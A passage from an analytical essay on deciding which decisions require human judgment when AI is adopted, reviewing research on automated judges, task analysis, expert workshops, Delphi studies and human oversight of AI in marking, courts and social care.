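The argument also applies mainly to goals, whereas most judgment requirements concern individual cases. A city council that adopts a benefits policy has authorised the goal, and software could decide every claim without breaking any link that Li and colleagues require. For individual decisions, they rely on existing rules that require a human signature, but they do not say which decisions should have such rules. They also leave society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate. An applicant may have good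 grounds to call a lender's threshold unfair even if the lender has every right to set it. A team can use the framework to specify who may change an agent's goal, but to justify a human reviewer for each case, it has to return to the arguments about disputed ends and unforeseen particulars.

### What an automated judge can replace

A paper from the same month seems to support the opposite view. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how Forum AI, the company where they all work, turns experts' reasoning into automated judges. Senior practitioners examined AI outputs in interviews and explained their assessments. Staff wrote standards from these explanations, other experts used the standards to label examples, and engineers adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the labels.

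The researchers tested this on AI answers about the news. The judge, built from expert standards, sorted cited sources into six types, flagged state-controlled outlets and decided whether an answer was politically neutral. On roughly 150 new items per task, it scored 0.81, 0.97 and 0.86 against the experts' agreed labels. These are F1 scores, which reach 1 only if the judge finds every item that belongs under a label and includes no others. Two coding agents that had to invent their own standards did much worse at spotting bad sources. Their agreement with the experts beyond chance was 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the judge.

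This is good evidence that a machine can apply a standard once experts have spelled it out, and it fits Grove and Meehl's findings about formulas. It also weakens the accuracy argument for having an expert label each item. But the judge matched the experts less closely on whole answers. When the researchers averaged the scores of all the sources in each answer, the judge's ranking of the answers correlated only 0.37 with the experts' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order.

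The agreed labels also hide the disagreements that matter most to the authority reason. Only two experts labelled each test set, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. When reasonable experts differ deeply, the method calls for a larger group and, if that group cannot agree, a majority vote, so a judge trained on such labels learns which side won. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as truth, that another panel might have set different targets, and that a single label erases ambiguity that may be meaningful. The experiment also could not have tested whether a machine may make decisions about a person's home or liberty, because labelling a source is not such a decision. The people who chose what counts as neutral exercised the authority here, and Li and colleagues would also give it to them.

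### Which decisions each reason covers

Accuracy is a reason to require human judgment when someone has measured that the reviewer improves the decisions, or when she can learn things the system cannot, like the doctor who knows about the broken leg. The team has to measure again whenever the system changes substantially, because the earlier result may no longer hold.

The authority reason covers decisions about disputed goals, such as whether to operate on a frail patient or which family to house first. It also covers cases that a rule's authors did not foresee and changes to the goals an AI agent is given. In a bail hearing, it covers only the decision about how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted. It does not cover predicting whether the defendant will return to court, which software may do better than a judge.

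Neither reason applies to proof checking or reconciling payments, and for some decisions requiring human judgment would do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes because of community pressure. Huq reports that when people chose where to dig instead, they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents could fairly claim a say in whose street the city dug up first, but whether a pipe is defective is a question of fact, and the tool predicted it better. Waiting for a person is also dangerous when damage happens faster than anyone can react, such as when an autonomous car is about to hit something.

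Human review can add errors even when it comes only on appeal. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* imagines a case in which mostly wealthy parents object to their children's low but correct grades, and fallible reviewers raise some of them. The total number of errors rises, and the families who knew how to complain benefit. Reviewers can also suffer. Li and colleagues warn that operators who lack evidence, time or power may carry a disproportionate share of the blame when a system fails. An employer who requires an employee to judge without providing those things makes her responsible for outcomes she cannot change.

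## Finding the decisions that need human judgment

Before applying the reasons for human judgment, an analyst needs a list of the decisions in a piece of work. At a bank that lends to small businesses, for instance, staff and software digitise an applicant's documents, check her identity, fetch a credit report, estimate the risk and make an offer. Each step contains smaller choices. A clerk who cannot read a figure on a bank statement may ask for another copy or guess. For each decision, the analyst writes down the options, who or what chooses between them now, what information goes into the choice, and what happens when the choice is wrong.

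She can then start sorting the decisions. Software can make a decision if a rule or the data settle it, as when an identity document has expired. She marks a decision for a person if it depends on a disputed goal or on facts about the applicant that are missing from the bank's data. Many decisions fit neither description at first because nobody has written down how the staff make them.

### Dividing work between people and machines

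The oldest well-known way to divide functions between people and machines is to compare what each does well. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed the strengths of each in a report on American air traffic control. They thought people were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from examples and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at working quickly, applying force, doing repetitive work, calculating and doing many things at once. An analyst who follows the list assigns each function to whichever side does it better. Parts of the list are out of date, since software now outperforms people at many kinds of pattern recognition. The list also doesn't help an analyst recognise which functions involve judgment.

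In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a finer scheme. They divided work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed a different degree of automation for each. Their scale has ten levels. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. The bank could automate the credit report entirely and keep the choice of offer at level 4. Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to check first how a level affects the person's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors are. But the scale doesn't distinguish a careful reviewer from a Cigna doctor signing denials in batches, because both fit level 5.

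Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that designers cannot replace a person with a machine in one part of a job and expect the rest to stay the same. Suppose the bank's software starts reading the statements. The loan officer still chooses the offer, so her role seems unchanged. But when she read the statements herself, she used to notice that a shop was paying its suppliers later every month, and now she sees only a total. The analyst therefore has to record what each decision depends on, as well as who makes it. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, similarly calls on the US Defense Department to define both the roles of people and machines and how they depend on each other.

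### Asking experts about cases they remember

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, know and try to achieve as they work. The analyst usually reads the manuals and watches the work first, then interviews experienced staff, writes up how they decide, and asks them to correct the result. The interviews are the hardest part, because experienced staff may not think of what they do as making decisions. When the psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders in the 1980s, many of them said that they did not make decisions, because they recognised a kind of fire and acted.

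Klein and his colleagues therefore asked about particular fires instead of about decision-making in general. They described the technique, the critical decision method, in 1989. With a loan officer, it might go like this:

1. **Choose an incident.** The interviewer asks for a difficult loan that the officer handled herself and on which her experience made a difference. She tells the story without interruption.
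2. **Build a timeline.** The interviewer tells the story back, the officer corrects it, and together they mark each moment when she could have acted differently or came to see the case differently.
3. **Go deeper.** At each mark the interviewer asks: What did you notice? What were you trying to achieve? Did this remind you of an earlier case? What else could you have done, and why didn't you?
4. **Change the facts.** What if the shop had been open for one year instead of ten? What would a new colleague have missed? When would you have passed the case to someone else?

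Suppose the officer lent to a bakery that the bank's model had marked as risky. When the analyst asks the deeper questions, she explains that the bakery's sales fell because the city had closed the street, and that the street was about to reopen. The analyst now knows about a decision point and a fact that the bank does not record. If several officers mention roadworks, the bank can add a field to its form. If every officer describes a different kind of fact, a longer form won't help, and the analyst has a good reason to keep a person making that decision.

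Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in a 1993 study of how nurses in neonatal intensive care recognise that a premature baby has an infection. More than a third of the signs the nurses described were missing from the medical literature of the time. This partly answers the worry that defining judgment in terms of reasons excludes hunches, since a good interviewer can sometimes turn a hunch into a reason.

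The interviews rely on memory, and people tidy up their stories and remember dramatic cases better than the routine ones that make up most of their work. A loan officer who fondly recalls lending to the bakery may have forgotten three similar loans that failed. The interviews also show how experts decide but not whether they decide well, so the analyst should compare their accounts with the outcomes.

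### A checklist built from other people's worries

An analyst who doesn't have months to spend on interviews can start from an existing list. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists what someone should consider before transferring a decision to an autonomous system. The researchers compiled the list at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research centre that the US government funds for the Navy. They drew their categories from almost 200 documents rather than from their own experts. The documents included targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, campaigns against autonomous weapons, and papers on facial recognition, loans and parole.

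This yielded 4,641 concerns. The team removed duplicates and any concerns that were unrelated to autonomy, neither legal nor ethical, or impossible to measure, test or act on. They sorted the remaining 565 into 13 "dimensions", including legal accountability, the necessity of autonomy, command and control, audit logs, training, and human-machine teaming. Stumborg and colleagues declined to rank the concerns, because importance depends on the mission and frequency is a poor guide to it. For example, only two of the documents mentioned whether a system can recognise an act of surrender.

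Each concern is a question, such as "Can the IAS communicate system malfunctions to the human operator?", where IAS means an intelligent autonomous system. Engineers can easily turn such a question into a requirement. A programme manager would discard the questions that do not apply and divide the rest into requirements the system must meet and those it should meet if money allows. The commander who receives the system then has to deal with the remaining risk.

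Human judgment appears in the list mainly under human-machine teaming. The question there is whether the design makes use of "the human's superior ability to exercise judgment", which assumes that human judgment is superior, something the bank would have to test. Stumborg and colleagues also argue that as long as a system does not act without human approval, the human has made the decision. By that standard, Cigna's doctors decided all 300,000 claims. An analyst can use the list to remember risks, but it is less useful for finding out whether anyone would actually judge the case. Removing concerns that nobody could measure or act on may have made this worse, because good judgment is hard to measure.

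To validate the list, the team sent it to Defense Department specialists who review, test or introduce autonomous systems, and asked whether its structure was sound and whether anything was missing. The team adopted many of their comments but set aside those that fell outside the study's scope or objected that a concern contradicted the position of the specialist's own organisation. This is a reasonable check for omissions, but nobody compared systems built with the list to systems built without it.

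### Decisions across a system's life

IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024) organises the search by stage of a system's lifecycle. This white paper on defence systems comes from a research group at the standards arm of IEEE, an engineers' association. It is meant to help people identify the technical considerations behind legal requirements and determine who is responsible at each point. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the framework's nine stages: before development; research and development; procurement; testing; training and human-system integration; political and strategic considerations; operational command; tactical use; and review, reuse or retirement.

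If the bank's analyst went through similar stages, she would find decisions that no loan officer sees. Before development, directors decide whether software should assess loans at all. During procurement, someone accepts the supplier's error rate. During testing, someone chooses which past applicants will represent future ones, and may leave out new immigrants because the bank has few records of them.

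The IEEE group drew on published research, IEEE's 2019 guidelines for ethical design and a 2021 paper on the challenges of autonomous weapons. IEEE's summary mentions no trial on a real system, and the group has no active project to turn the framework into a standard. Others have adopted it, though. The AutoPractices Project organised its toolkit around the nine stages, with contributions from 49 people in surveys, interviews and workshops, and Shanahan urged the Defense Department to use almost the same stages. This suggests that the stages are convenient, but not that they help analysts find decisions they would otherwise have missed.

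### Scoring a role before automating it

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the AI lab at the Spanish bank Santander, argue in *When Not to Automate* that firms count the savings from automation but not the costs that emerge more slowly. They propose a calculation in which an analyst fills in 40 fields about a role, five of which are only for written explanation. The analyst then takes the role through five gates in order and stops at the first one it fails. Each risk score runs from 0 to 1.

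| Check | The role fails if | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | automation saves less than 15% | a person keeps the role |
| Loss of tacit knowledge | the score is 0.70 or more | a person keeps the role |
| Loss of resilience | the score is 0.70 or more | a person keeps the role |
| Regulatory exposure | the score is 0.70 or more | AI does the work, a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | the score is 0.70 or more | AI assists, a person decides |
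| Weighted average of the four risks | the average is 0.60 or more | AI does the work, a person supervises |

The tacit-knowledge score, for example, is

0.4(1 − κ) + 0.3·IR + 0.3·CM

κ measures how fully someone could write down the role's judgment, IR how hard the knowledge would be to rebuild, and CM how much damage errors do. For a role that takes five years' experience, with values of 0.41, 0.44 and 0.64, the score is 0.56, so the role passes this gate. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues work through four made-up but typical roles. The analyst would automate invoice entry. She would leave senior reviews of software architecture with people because of tacit knowledge (0.80), and the first response to software failures because of resilience (0.82). A coach for managers would keep making the decisions, with help from AI, because of trust (0.83).

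These results depend heavily on what the analyst enters. In one field, she rates from 1 to 5 how much expert judgment the role requires, which is largely what she was trying to find out. The coach's tacit-knowledge score is only 0.08, close to the 0.00 for invoice entry, and many coaches would dispute that. Another limitation is that the protocol measures what the firm could lose by removing a role, not whether a case needs judgment. A British loan-approval role scores 0.85 on regulatory exposure, partly because of the example's assumption that regulation requires a person in the loop. In the resulting arrangement, AI does the work and a person supervises, so nobody has to judge any individual loan.

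One part of the resilience score seems to work backwards. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues argue that people make a firm more resilient because they fail differently from machines when something new happens. Yet a role gets a lower risk score if its holders detect novel threats. With the paper's weights, changing the threat-detection field from "no" to "yes" lowers the resilience score by about 0.17, so a role that failed at 0.82 would pass at 0.65. The role would be easier to automate because someone in it catches new threats, which makes sense only if that detection would continue after the role was automated.

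It is more useful to assess automation decisions together, because each can look harmless on its own. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues calculate the share of a process's working time that a firm has automated, and issue a warning at 80% or more. If a lender automates all five steps of its loan process, each for good reasons, nobody is left who could run it by hand. But the warning disappears if regulation requires a human role in at least one step. A legally required reviewer would therefore remove the warning even if she approved everything, whereas a good reviewer the lender kept voluntarily would not.

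The lab set the weights and thresholds by internal consensus in early 2026, and adjusted the 0.60 limit to fit the four examples that illustrate it. Three of the four results would stay the same if the deciding threshold rose by 14%, and the fourth would stay the same however much it rose. So the outcomes do not depend on an exact threshold, but they could still be wrong. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say that a comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet, and that nobody has measured whether two analysts would fill in the fields the same way. They also admit that a firm could adjust the settings to justify cuts it had already decided on, so they want a named approver to sign every change.

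### What workers and AI experts say

Workers can also say directly where they think a person should stay involved. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford survey of 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. It covered 844 tasks from the US Labor Department's job database, all done on a computer at least monthly. The researchers recruited workers through LinkedIn and two online work platforms between January and May 2025. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview. Then, after prompts about job security, enjoyment and what makes a task hard, they rated only tasks they knew. Separately, 52 AI experts rated what AI could do at the time, with at least two rating each task. The dataset is called WORKBank.

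Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1, where AI does the task alone, to H5, where AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. H3 is defined as an equal partnership that outperforms either side alone, although experiments on people working with AI often fail to find this advantage.

Workers welcomed full automation for 46.1% of tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was 17.1%. Workers and experts chose the same level on the Human Agency Scale for only 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for the remaining quarter they chose less. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 occupations. The experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents. Editors were the only workers who mostly chose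 H5, while the experts mostly chose it only for mathematicians and aerospace engineers.

Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' levels as wishes, but the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about facts. Some of the gap may exist because workers know of difficulties the experts overlooked, or because experts know of AI abilities the workers had not seen. The experts also did not agree especially well on their ratings, with an agreement score of 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Those ratings describe the AI of early 2025 and are now out of date.

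An analyst can use the disagreements to choose which tasks to ask about in interviews. If credit analysts insist on H4 for a task that experts rate H1, the interviewer should ask them for an incident in which the software would have gone wrong. They may describe one, or they may be worried about their jobs, which is legitimate but isn't evidence that the task needs human judgment. Neither group's rating settles who should have authority over a loan, because the survey didn't include that question.

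### Splitting a single task

The tasks in WORKBank are large. Analysing an applicant's finances to determine the risk of lending, for example, combines finding facts with deciding what they mean, and a single rating for the whole task can hide a sensible division of the work between people and AI. Arakawa and Yakura, in *AI for human assessment*, found such a division in the work of professional assessors, who interview employees and judge whether they are suited to a role such as a management post. The researchers worked with a Japanese assessment company and held a workshop with two assessors. Both doubted that AI should make the whole assessment, because so much depends on the individual. But they wanted help noticing gestures, changes of expression and other behaviour that they might miss when they were tired or already had an opinion.

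Arakawa and Yakura therefore had the AI observe and left the judgment to the assessor. Their program flags moments in a recorded interview when a person's behaviour is unusual for that person. The assessor reviews those moments, considers the context and may revise her opinion. When the researchers tried the program on videos of real assessments, its flags did not fully match the assessors' notes, but the assessors thought it would help. They could usually work out why it had flagged a moment, which helped them keep trusting it when a flag was wrong.

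The workshop had two people, and the study did not measure whether the final assessments improved, so it shows only that the division is workable. Dekker and Woods's objection also applies, since the flags determine what the assessor watches again. A candidate who was uneasy throughout might do nothing unusual by his own standards, so the flags could miss him. An assessor who also watches part of the interview without flags could notice his unease.

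### Upstream decisions and unfamiliar cases

A loan officer could describe every hard case of her career without mentioning the committee that set the minimum credit score, so interviews with her would miss that decision. WORKBank would miss it too, because its tasks come from existing jobs, and so would the Santander fields, because they describe roles one at a time. The IEEE stages are the best of these tools for finding it. In *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out that organisations set goals, acceptable risks and the division of work between people and machines long before engineers write code. They want planners to start keeping records at that point and to ask which forms of human judgment must remain central. They also warn that a list of stages can become a checklist that looks responsible but prevents nothing. The bank's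 analyst could reduce that danger by writing beside each upstream decision who made it, why, and who may reopen it.

Cases that nobody has faced are harder to find, because experts cannot remember them and no document describes them. "What if" questions in an interview help a little, although the officer will mostly invent variations on what she knows. WORKBank leaves out tasks that do not exist yet. Stumborg and colleagues come closer to covering such cases, with a dimension on missions so long or wide-ranging that the original assumptions stop holding, but they concede that nobody can test every configuration of such a system. Shanahan would test advanced systems in exercises and war games before anyone used them in combat, which would reveal some of these cases in advance.

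For the rest, the analyst can at least specify the conditions under which the bank tested its software, and name a person who takes over outside them. If the model was trained on data from years of low interest rates, a sharp rise should send applications to that person. But some new cases look ordinary. For example, a credit report won't show that a flood closed the applicant's shop yesterday. So the bank also needs people to read a random sample of the applications its software handled as routine, and to add any decisions that need human judgment to the analyst's list.

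## Expert workshops and co-design as sources of requirements

The bank's analyst now has a list of decisions and individual interviews with loan officers. She still doesn't know where the officers disagree, or how they would behave when using a review screen that hasn't been built yet. She can find out some of this in an expert workshop, a structured meeting in which people with relevant knowledge work through cases or designs to produce a stated result. If she also lets the officers or the applicants shape the screen, instead of only asking for their opinions, she is doing co-design.

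### Origins in Scandinavia and use in legal AI

In the early 1970s, the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with his country's Iron and Metal Workers' Union to help its members understand the computer systems their employers were bringing in and bargain over them. A decade later, in the UTOPIA project, Nordic graphic workers' unions and researchers designed tools for laying out newspaper pages. The researchers built mock-ups from cardboard and plywood, and typographers acted out their work on them. This let typographers who knew nothing about programming show where a tool got in the way.

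According to *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022), early participatory designers liked mock-ups for two reasons. Designers who modelled a workplace from a distance captured an idealised version of it and missed what the workers knew but had never written down. Technical language gave the designers an advantage in any discussion.

Delgado and colleagues studied the Legal Track, a rare case of lawyers designing AI together with computer scientists. It ran from 2006 to 2011 at a research conference hosted by NIST, the American standards agency. In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and lawyers used to read every candidate document to decide whether it was relevant. The organisers turned this work into an extended role play with imaginary lawsuits. In the later years a senior lawyer decided what counted as relevant in each lawsuit,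 and each research team could question that lawyer for up to ten hours before its software sorted the documents. Volunteers then checked samples of the results, and a team that disagreed with a volunteer could appeal to the senior lawyer.

In this arrangement, a lawyer used discretion at two points, in defining relevance and in ruling on disputed documents. Software classified most of the other documents without anyone judging them. Researchers could also count errors by using the lawyer's rulings as the standard. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack reported in 2011 that two teams using such software found on average 77% of the relevant documents, compared with 59% for human reviewers, and picked far fewer irrelevant ones. The comparison favours the software because Grossman and Cormack chose two of the strongest teams.

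Lawyers first used the technique in a civil case in 2012, and by 2015 some influential judges were recommending it. Delgado and colleagues credit much of this to the role play, which let each profession see how the other worked, and to the organisers' refusal to simplify the task. But lawyers were also under pressure to cut costs. In 2012 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, urged them to stop relying on people to read every document, so courts might have accepted the software anyway.

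The Scandinavian unions wanted power over working conditions as well as better tools. Many later projects kept the mock-ups but dropped the bargaining. Delgado and colleagues cite projects that used participatory techniques to make people comfortable with a system that designers had already largely finished.

### Running a workshop

Suppose an analyst wants to know what a loan officer should weigh when the bank's model rates a shop as risky because its sales have fallen. Before holding a workshop, she decides what it must produce, such as a list of the facts an officer needs on the screen and a record of every disagreement about them. A workshop held to explore attitudes to AI will not give her this information.

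Seniority is a poor guide for choosing workshop participants. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only if their work has regular patterns and they find out whether they were right. A loan officer gets only some of this feedback, because she learns within a few years which borrowers defaulted but never learns which of the applicants she rejected would have repaid. In 2003, David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed testing expertise by checking whether people give different answers to different cases and the same answer when a case is repeated. The analyst can easily test for consistency by including the same shop's application twice under different names. This reveals noise but not bias, so she still needs to check the answers against outcomes where the bank has them.

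Shop owners know better than the officer how a refusal affects them, and she is not an expert on what the bank owes a struggling high street. The analyst therefore also invites some shop owners, a junior officer, someone from the complaints desk and at least one person who thinks the project is a mistake.

The workshop organizer prepares about eight files from real applications, with the names removed. Some should be routine. The model should be wrong in some files, and in at least one it should be right but look wrong. Otherwise participants will learn during the morning that distrusting the model is always safe.

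Participants decide each file alone and write down their decision, their reasons and any information they needed but could not find in the file. They discuss the files only afterwards, so that a regional manager's opinion cannot sway the others' first answers. They concentrate on the files where their answers differ. The facilitator changes a fact and asks who would now decide differently, or participants rearrange a paper version of the screen and use it to decide the next file.

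Suppose five of six loan officers would lend to a florist and one would not. A majority vote would lose the sixth officer's reason, which may be the most useful thing said in the workshop. The bank can check its records if she thinks florists rarely recover from a bad spring, but if she thinks the bank should not lend to people who might lose their homes, records can't settle the matter and someone with authority over lending policy has to decide. The workshop notes should include her reason as well as the vote count.

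Afterwards, two people separately label each point in the notes with a short code, such as "cause of the fall" or "owner's home at risk". They compare codes, discuss the differences and group the codes into themes. The analyst then sends the write-up to the participants for correction. Some may withdraw a remark that was true but embarrassing, such as that they seldom open the accounts, so the analyst keeps the original notes and marks what changed.

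### The Delphi method

If the regional manager also decides on promotions, officers who have to defend their written answers in front of her may still not be frank. In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at RAND in the 1950s, the experts never meet. In an early experiment, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Over five questionnaires, the highest estimate fell from a hundred times the lowest to about twice the lowest.

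A typical Delphi study goes like this:

1. The organiser asks each expert the same questions privately, and asks for reasons.
2. She sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread, with the reasons but without names.
3. The experts answer again, and those who remain far from the median explain why.
4. She repeats this until the answers stop changing, or for a number of rounds that she fixed beforehand.

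The bank's analyst might ask participants to rate, from 1 to 9, how important it is that the officer sees monthly sales. She should set the threshold for agreement in advance, perhaps 75% of the ratings at 7 or above, because it is easy to choose one that fits the results afterwards.

In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups had outperformed a simple pooling of individual answers in 12 studies and done worse in two. They had outperformed ordinary meetings in five and done worse in one. These experiments mostly use forecasts or quantities, where researchers can look up the right answer, but nobody can look up how important a sales figure is. The answers may also converge because experts get tired or drift towards the median, and those who disagree most may stop replying. Delphi participants never meet, so they can't build a screen together. The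 analyst could hold a workshop first and then use Delphi to have a larger group rate the draft requirements.

### Checking an AI that marks exams

Experts may not work the way they say they do. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. Most preferred a pair towards the right of the table but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. A workshop organiser can reduce this problem by giving people the task before asking them about it.

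Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran co-design workshops with twelve people experienced in marking exams, six from computer science and six from psychology. They worked in groups of three, each meeting twice for two hours. In the first session, participants received 82 answers to two exam questions, a model solution, and the points that an OpenAI model had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check the marking, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Each participant then wrote their experiences on sticky notes, which the group sorted by similarity. In the second session, they noted eight ideas in eight minutes and made a paper mock-up of the screen they would want.

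One student's answer shows why marking can require judgment. Students had to say which starting numbers would make a short program stop. The program stops for odd numbers from 5 upwards and otherwise runs forever. The student wrote that it stops for every number from 5 upwards and runs forever below 5. The first part is wrong, and the second is true but leaves out the even numbers above 5. The marking scheme allowed one point for each part, and the AI awarded none. A strict marker might do the same, but a generous one might give a point.

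The researchers told participants to oversee the AI, but most marked the tests again and compared the points, which they found slow and frustrating. One participant understood the task but said the layout of the answers brought back old marking habits. On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some tests, such as those with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worse, or those of students who had narrowly failed. If the researchers had only asked people how they would oversee an AI, they might have heard about this sampling but not about the effect of the layout.

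Faas and colleagues derived four "user requirements" from these discussions: overseers need to understand their role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues and with the AI. An engineer would call these needs rather than requirements, because a tester could not check them as written. They then combined the four with SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. This produced twelve design considerations. Faas and colleagues do not offer them as rules, because following one can work against another. For example, a screen that shows how many tests nobody has checked gives useful feedback but may lead the overseer to go back to checking them all.

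A design team would have to write the requirements itself. The right-hand column below gives illustrations that do not come from the study.

| What participants did or wanted | Matching consideration | A requirement that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| They marked every answer again, partly because of the layout | How the screen affects the user's idea of her role | The screen lists the answers the examiner must mark herself and hides the AI's points until she has done so |
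| They wanted to start where the AI was least confident | What information about the AI helps the user | The examiner can sort answers by confidence, and the provider shows on past exams that the AI's low-confidence marks are wrong more often |
| They wanted to save students from failing unjustly | How the user can contribute in a way that matters to her | No student fails until an examiner has marked every answer to which the AI gave less than full points |

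Some of the groups' ideas would make human judgment less likely. Two groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting a single test, and some participants also removed the option to change marks directly, so that users would not slip back into marking. Faas and colleagues treat this re-marking as a confusion of roles, but if a university wants a person to judge every student's work, marking the answers is that person's job and the screen should not discourage it. One participant said that somebody should be responsible for the grade and that it could not be the AI. The university has to decide before the workshop whether it wants a human judgment on each student or only human oversight of the system, because participants will design very different screens for the two.

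The briefing may also have influenced the results. Participants were told that such systems come into use only if they are very good, and that the evidence shows people cannot make them more accurate. People who hear this first may be more likely to call thorough checking pointless. The participants were all between 20 and 32, hardly any had used AI for marking, and nobody represented the students whose marks were at stake. Faas and colleagues did not report how many errors the participants caught, so they may have caught more with the slow method that everyone disliked than with the sampling they preferred.

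### What twelve judges would keep for themselves

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held three focus groups with judges in the United Kingdom. Five of the judges sat on the Supreme Court, one in the Court of Appeal, five in the High Court and one in the County Court. Each group spent an hour discussing how judges work now, where a person should lead, and what AI might take over. The judges did not decide cases or design an interface during the sessions. One researcher coded the transcripts.

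The judges' answers depended on the court. On appeal, setting out the facts is tedious because a lower court has already established them, and AI could help. In a court that hears a case first, the facts may depend on who is telling the truth, and a judge who mostly hears such cases put this task "very much on the human side of the boundary". An analyst who listed "summarise the facts" as a single decision point would miss this difference. The judges wanted people to decide about prison and about taking children from their parents, but one could imagine a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car.

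Judges may favour the conclusion that judging requires human judges because it protects their own work. One judge showed signs of this, saying they could not imagine AI replacing most judgment writing and mentioning that colleagues enjoy writing in their own style. But another said that human involvement makes most sentencing for minor offences worse because personal preferences affect the result, which is hard to dismiss as self-protection. The choice of participants may matter more than self-protection. Only one of the twelve judges sat in the County Court, which hears small claims, so most of them would lose no work if software took over these claims.

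Judges in two of the groups also said that a hearing before a human being gives litigants a kind of release, and that losers can move on if they feel someone has listened to them. This may well be true, but no litigants took part. Researchers could test the claim by asking people who had lost.

Twelve judges are too few to represent their profession, but enough to reveal its common concerns. If 30% of judges share a worry and would mention it if asked, the chance that at least one of twelve randomly chosen judges raises it is 1 − 0.7¹², or nearly 99%. A show of hands is much less informative. Even if 22% of all judges reject an idea, the chance that twelve randomly chosen judges all support it is 0.78¹², or about 5%. The real uncertainty is greater because the workshop's judges were not a random sample. Solovey and colleagues suggest a broad survey as a next step.

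Their study produced themes and a table of hoped-for benefits, but no requirements. They describe it as formative, meaning that it should guide later work. One judge wished for a legal research tool that cross-references everything, so that the reader can see at once that a source is genuine. This comes close to a requirement because a developer could build it and a tester could check it.

### Patients and regulators discuss professionals

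The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England, wanted to know what guidance these professionals need when they use AI. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38 people attended an online workshop on this question on 27 February 2026: 17 service users, 16 regulators, one representative of a voluntary register of practitioners and four others. The organisers did not invite professionals who use AI because a national commission was consulting their professional bodies separately.

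In the morning, participants discussed the questions with others of the same background, and in the afternoon the organisers mixed the groups. This is a sensible way to handle differences in status, since a patient may find it easier to contradict a regulator after working out her view among other patients. Participants wrote comments on shared online boards, and the organisers did not record who wrote them. The groups had only 20 minutes to discuss what guidance a scenario called for and another 20 to discuss who was responsible.

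In one scenario, a social worker uses an AI tool to summarise a conversation with a man called Kai. The summary includes suicidal thoughts that Kai never mentioned. The social worker, who has too many cases, skims the transcript and files the summary, and Kai has to go through a distressing emergency assessment. The group saw little need for new rules, because professionals must already ensure their records are accurate, as they do with dictated notes. But it thought that guidance could help professionals insist on time to check, because they could show it to an employer who is pressing for faster work.

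The social worker may have known the rule but lacked the time to follow it. In 1999 Michael Cabana and his colleagues reviewed 76 studies of why doctors do not follow clinical guidelines. Some doctors did not know the guideline, while others disagreed with it, kept to their old habits or lacked time. Better wording would mainly help the doctors who did not know or understand the guideline. An employer who wants accurate records would also have to limit caseloads, and nobody at the workshop could require that.

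Many participants did not want professionals to take the blame for failures of the whole system. Smith and colleagues describe a professional blamed in this way with Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. But participants reached no clear idea of how to determine who is responsible. Smith and colleagues say their summary of the findings offers points for further work rather than recommendations.

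They do suggest conditions that regulators could set. The professional would have to confirm that the tool is approved for the purpose, follow the instructions, check the output for "face validity" (whether it looks plausible), and report errors. With some work these could become requirements, but the plausibility check would not have helped Kai. The entry looked plausible because a social worker's client may well have suicidal thoughts. To find the error, the social worker had to remember the conversation or read the transcript.

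The scenarios probably influenced the answers, because a group shown only problems tends to ask for more checks. In four of the five, an AI tool had failed someone, and in the fifth a radiographer could not tell whether it had. No scenario showed a tool catching something that a professional had missed.

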